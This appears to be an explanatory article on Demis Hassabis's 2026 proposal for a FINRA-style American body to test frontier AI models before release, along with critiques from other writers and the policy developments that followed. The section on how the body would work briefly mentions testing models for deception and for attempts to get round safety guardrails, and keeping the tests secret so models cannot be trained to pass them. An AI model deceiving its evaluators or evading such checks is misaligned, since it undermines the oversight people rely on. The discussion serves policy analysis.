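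Their own proposal is "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to outdo people at any important task they do and can also do tasks they can't. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks. This is sensible, but somebody still has to decide which tasks are important, and that could be as contentious as the meaning of "general". The paper also recommends world models, the approach LeCun was leaving Meta to pursue, so he too had a professional interest in the outcome.

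### Musk's endorsement and the coverage

Elon Musk sided with Hassabis, writing "Demis is right". He gave no reasons, and as the head of xAI he was also trying to build AGI, so his endorsement added nothing to the argument, but it got a good deal of attention in the coverage. *AI titans Demis Hassabis, Yann LeCun clash*, a news report from India, mentioned Musk's support before it explained what AGI was. Goldfeder and colleagues attribute the distinction between general and universal intelligence to "Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis".

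The Indian report also presented the dispute as partly about whether AI could ever match human capabilities. LeCun had not denied that it could, and two months later he put his name to a paper calling for machines that surpass people. The Decoder took Hassabis's post as a sign that DeepMind was confident AGI was approaching, but the passages it quotes contain no forecast. Its article includes better evidence: Legg said on DeepMind's podcast that a "minimal AGI" could arrive as early as 2028.

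Hassabis and LeCun were closer on the state of the technology than these reports implied. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI, and Fortune (2026) reported that both men doubted that large language models were a path to human-level intelligence. They still disagreed in May, when The Decoder placed Oriol Vinyals, then a co-lead of Gemini, somewhere between them. Vinyals said that seven years earlier he would probably have called the latest models AGI, but he thought they still lacked the ability to learn from experience and produce real breakthroughs. Learning from experience is close to what LeCun and his co-authors want to measure, and producing breakthroughs is close to what Hassabis expects of AGI.

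## The July 2026 essay on AGI timelines and a standards body

Hassabis's most widely seen X post contains his essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which he published on 14 July 2026, three weeks before he changed jobs. He proposes an American standards body to test the most capable AI models before their release, and he considers this urgent because he predicts that AGI will arrive soon. Hassabis is confident that researchers can deal with the technical risks if they have enough time, but he thinks they don't have it because of a commercial and geopolitical race.

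### The forecast

Hassabis wrote that AGI was "probably only a few short years away". He gave no year, though he had been more specific in speech.

| When (2026) | Where | What he said | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Davos | 50% chance within the decade; also five to ten years | 2030 or later |
| May | Interview with Axios | Around 2030, possibly 2029 | 2029–2030 |
| July | The essay | "A few short years" | None given |
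| August | Note to staff | "Close at hand" | None given |
| October | Interview with The Wall Street Journal | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

The two January figures come from Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*. They are only loosely consistent, since "within the decade" could mean by 2030 or by 2036. In May, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis "still" broadly expected AGI around 2030, which suggests he had meant 2030 all along. If he shortened his forecast to three to five years at the start of 2026, as 程 says, he did so after Davos.

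A few years from July 2026 most naturally means 2029 or 2030, so the essay repeated the May forecast. The October forecast was a change, because its range no longer included 2030.

Hassabis's account of the remaining obstacles changed more than his predicted date for AGI. In January he thought AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs, and Kahn lists the gaps Hassabis identified: learning from a few examples, learning continuously, long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. By May he was more confident that the industry had found the right technical path, and he pointed to the progress of AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. The essay mentions no missing breakthroughs. Perhaps he no longer thought they were needed, but he didn't explain the omission.

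The essay's best-known phrase, "the foothills of the singularity", came from Hassabis's conference speech in May. He told Axios afterwards that he had used some "a little bit provocative" terms because he wanted governments, economists and the public to prepare with more urgency. He seems to believe the forecast, but he chose the phrase for its effect, and it adds no information about when AGI will arrive. The same is true of his estimate that AGI will have perhaps ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, for which he gives no calculation.

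### How the standards body would work

Hassabis's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. The industry pays for it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. The AI version would work like this:

1. The body picks a set of benchmarks and sets thresholds on them. A model that reaches the thresholds is "Frontier-class", and its developer is a "Frontier Lab".
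2. The lab shares the model with the body up to 30 days before release. At first this is voluntary.
3. The body tests the model for dangerous abilities, for example in cybersecurity and biology. Federal agencies and the US national laboratories help with tests that bear on national security.
4. Once the tests have proved "effective and robust", a frontier model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States.
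5. After release, the lab and the body work together on any critical vulnerabilities.

In the second step, Hassabis wrote "up to" 30 days, so a lab could hand over its model a few days before the launch and still comply. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, gave the period as "at least" 30 days, which would be a much stricter rule.

The tests would also look for signs of deception and attempts to get round safety guardrails. Hassabis suggests updating them every quarter or so, because models soon score so highly on a benchmark that it stops being useful. The labs would help design the tests at first. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so labs couldn't train their models to pass them.

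Frontier Labs would also be encouraged to publish technical details of their models, vet key staff, protect their systems from intruders and spend enough on safety research. Models below the thresholds, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The rules could cover frontier models from any country, including open models, which anyone can download and run.

The testing thresholds are one of the weaker parts of the plan. Hassabis wants to update them as AI improves. If that means raising them, a model that needed testing in 2026 could be exempt in 2028 while being just as useful to someone planning an attack. He warned in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* that open models could have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities within 18 months. Open models usually trail the best closed ones, so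 a rising threshold could exempt the models he was worried about. The body could avoid this by also keeping a fixed list of dangerous abilities that trigger a test regardless of a model's general performance.

Benchmark scores are also easy to lower on purpose. Hassabis told Axios that labs would want the "frontier" label for its prestige. That is plausible while testing is voluntary, but less so once a failed test can keep a model off the American market. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, proposes starting with a threshold based on the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, set at 10^26 floating-point operations. Thomas accepts that this measures scale rather than ability, but a developer knows the figure in advance and can't reduce it by having the model do badly in a test.

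### Money, the board and a possible slowdown

Industry would provide most of the money, since the standards body would need a lot of computing power and would compete with AI companies for staff. Thomas says a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, more than Congress allows civil servants to earn.

In the essay, Hassabis says the board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives, but not how many. He was more specific with Axios, which reported that he wanted an independent majority, including Turing Award winners. Thomas also wants an independent majority, but thinks eminent academics are the wrong choice. The board would approve rules and settle disputes while its staff designed the tests, so he would prefer people good at challenging companies, more like activist investors.

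Hassabis writes that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs "if deemed necessary". This is by far the strongest power in the plan, but he gives it only half a sentence and doesn't explain who would decide to use it, what evidence they would need or how anyone would check that a lab had slowed down. Competitors who agree to hold back can also break antitrust law, and Thomas thinks a statute would have to make an exception for cooperation on safety.

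Testing models before release would not by itself slow development, because a lab can keep using and improving a model that it hasn't released. This is a problem for Hassabis, who worries about systems that improve themselves, because a lab could use such a system for months to build its successor without submitting either one for testing. Thomas would close this gap by requiring labs to test the models they use internally as well.

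### From an American body to international standards

Hassabis presents the American body as a starting point for shared international standards, but he proposes no treaty or international organisation. He says the body would "ideally" lead other countries to agree on how to manage the most serious risks while giving everyone access to the benefits.

The plan could still have effects abroad. If models had to pass the tests before being deployed in the United States, the requirement would also apply to foreign companies that wanted American customers. Kahn compares this to medicine, where many countries rely heavily on the US Food and Drug Administration's decisions. But he points out that a government could build a dangerous model for its own military and never try to sell it in America.

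Other governments might also distrust the results. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to let an industry-funded American body set international standards. The three would reserve seats for allied governments from the beginning. Thomas describes a clearer long-term answer from Google's own policy paper, in which each country tests its own companies' models and recognises the others' approvals. That would require countries to trust one another's tests, which the United States and China are a long way from doing.

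### A personal essay and a company plan

Hassabis published the essay on X and Substack on a Tuesday morning as part of a larger campaign for the plan. He had already spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other laboratories. He also gave Axios an exclusive interview and was due in Washington the following week to lobby for the plan. News outlets described the essay differently. Bloomberg's report, reprinted as Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), mentions "a post on X". Kahn wrote of an essay on social media, and Axios called it a "personal manifesto".

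Hassabis picked a good time to propose a standards body, because an organisation with published rules must have looked attractive compared with the government's recent interventions. In June the government had imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. Both companies thought the government had overreacted, according to Claims Journal.

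Thomas calls the July text a "personal essay", but he also reports that Google had published its own plan for a FINRA-style regulator, called "FARO", in June. Hassabis signed the essay with his titles at Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs. Nguyen and colleagues call the plan "Google's proposal", and Hassabis called it "our proposal" in September. The standards body is therefore better read as company policy that he helped make famous, although the passages about human purpose and making "sand think" are obviously his.

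Thomas proposed a FINRA for AI in April, before Google did, although Kahn traces the idea to Hassabis's essay. It is also unclear whether the essay influenced the government. Three days after it appeared, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, which White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing. Officials had almost certainly begun work on that plan before the essay appeared. They may have drawn on Hassabis's private briefings or Google's June paper, but Bloomberg's report doesn't establish where the plan came from.

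### Support from competitors

Hassabis's competitors were unusually positive about the proposal. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called it "thoughtful", and Musk thought it a good starting point for discussion. Microsoft's head, Satya Nadella, and the head of its AI division, Mustafa Suleyman, both endorsed it. Even David Sacks, a former White House adviser who generally opposes regulation of technology, saw merit in it and preferred it to direct government regulation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who called the framework "excellent".

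A voluntary scheme needs this kind of support because it can't work without the main laboratories. But several of these people run companies that the body would test, so their approval is weak evidence that it would be strict. Large companies also have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated approval process, and Axios reports that critics fear the rules would protect these companies from smaller competitors. The exemption for models below the frontier answers part of this objection, but it doesn't help a start-up that is about to reach the frontier.

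Dario Amodei had already published a rival plan. He wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block a dangerous model from its first day. Altman prefers an international forum led by the United States and modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would certify countries as well as companies. Axios stresses how much the three men agree on, including outside testing before release. They disagree mainly about who should make the final decision.

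There is a decent argument for Hassabis's gradual approach. Nguyen and colleagues say that there is no settled science of testing frontier models, and a regulator with poor tests could block safe models and approve dangerous ones. An administration that has repeatedly rejected a licensing system is also more likely to accept a gradual approach.

Hassabis's own forecast is the best argument against starting with a voluntary period. If AGI is only a few years away, a long voluntary period could use up much of the time in which the body was supposed to be useful. He writes that formalisation "could quickly follow" once the tests work, but he sets no deadline and doesn't say who would judge whether they work. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now leads the safety organisation LawZero, raised the same concern. Bengio understood the pragmatic case for starting with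 volunteers, but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory rules and independent audits of compliance.

### Is FINRA a good model?

FINRA's record is not encouraging. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerages that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to follow the rules. Kahn also cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which looked at FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted". In the first year FINRA labelled none, although SLCG counted at least 13 that qualified. SLCG advises firms involved in securities litigation and may not be neutral, but zero is low even without relying on its judgement.

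Nguyen and colleagues make a similar comparison with credit-rating agencies, which took money from the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to limit such conflicts by giving public representatives 12 board seats and the industry 10, but Nguyen and colleagues doubt that this is enough. They would use only non-industry money to define "safe", let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, and have public-interest institutions do the evaluations. They would also tie funding to access in long-term agreements, so that a lab couldn't quietly withdraw either after a bad result. Their plan is more complicated than Hassabis's, but it deals with the conflict of interest more directly than a board majority can.

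FINRA also has powers that Hassabis's body would lack at first. Thomas lists compulsory membership as a key feature of organisations like FINRA, and their rules have the force of law. He calls enforcement the least developed part of the AI proposals, which don't specify who would check compliance or what would happen if a lab disputed a result. In his version, a lab could appeal to the board, then to the supervising agency, then to a federal court. Congress would have to pass a law to make all this binding, so Hassabis could only have hoped for a voluntary body by the end of 2026.

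FINRA has never had to protect military secrets, because examining stockbrokers doesn't produce them, but a test of an AI model might show that it can design a new weapon. Nguyen and colleagues warn that an organisation with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. They want rules for handling classified findings in place before a test produces one.

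In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court let presidents remove the heads of independent agencies at will. Thomas thinks the ruling strengthens the case for a private body, because the president couldn't dismiss its board. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, is less hopeful, because the official supervising the body would still work for the president. Under Thomas's design, that official would approve the body's budget and rules and could veto new board members, so a private board would make political interference harder but wouldn't prevent it.

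Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, prefers the example of international accounting standards. In 1973 the profession set up a committee to write them, and it remained "a club" for about 25 years. The SEC then refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it changed, and in 2001 a board independent of the industry took over. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards. This is a better precedent than FINRA for Hassabis's hope that a private body could end up setting rules for the world. But the change to an independent board took 28 years, and Hassabis expects AGI within a few years.

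### What happened to the plan

Hassabis told Axios in July that he wanted the standards body running "before year-end" and that the signals from the administration were "very positive". By early December there was no public sign of the body.

The government was working on two easily confused projects. One was a voluntary system in which federal officials would review new models themselves. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) described it as nearly finished on 29 July, although it was still unclear what counted as a frontier model and whether the system was truly voluntary. The framework was still secret on 9 September. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to publish it, and that open-source developers had largely missed out on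 a preview.

The other was the self-regulatory body, which was much closer to what Hassabis wanted. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that officials had circulated a draft order to create one, citing two people who had seen a draft. By 28 August progress had reportedly stalled, which Hess (2026) also noted in *US still pinning down AI approach*. It was also uncertain who would oversee the body. Bloomberg reported in July that it would answer to the SEC, but Gadinis wrote in September that the Treasury wanted it to report to a Treasury official.

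That same week Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 29 September he met the heads of leading technology companies at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms: press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names Google among the signatories and says the audits would include external ones. The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. Outside audits are some progress, but companies checking their own controls falls far short of an independent body testing their models.

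In early October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy, after ordering the executive branch to stop using the term "artificial intelligence". Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* lists the force's four leaders, all government officials, who include the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. They report to Trump and Wiles.

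Thomas had wanted the Commerce Department's testing centre to become the new body's supervisor, but the centre was losing its independence. Its director had resigned in July after about three months in the job. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre, by then renamed to include "Super Intelligence", had been asked to report informally to a White House office.
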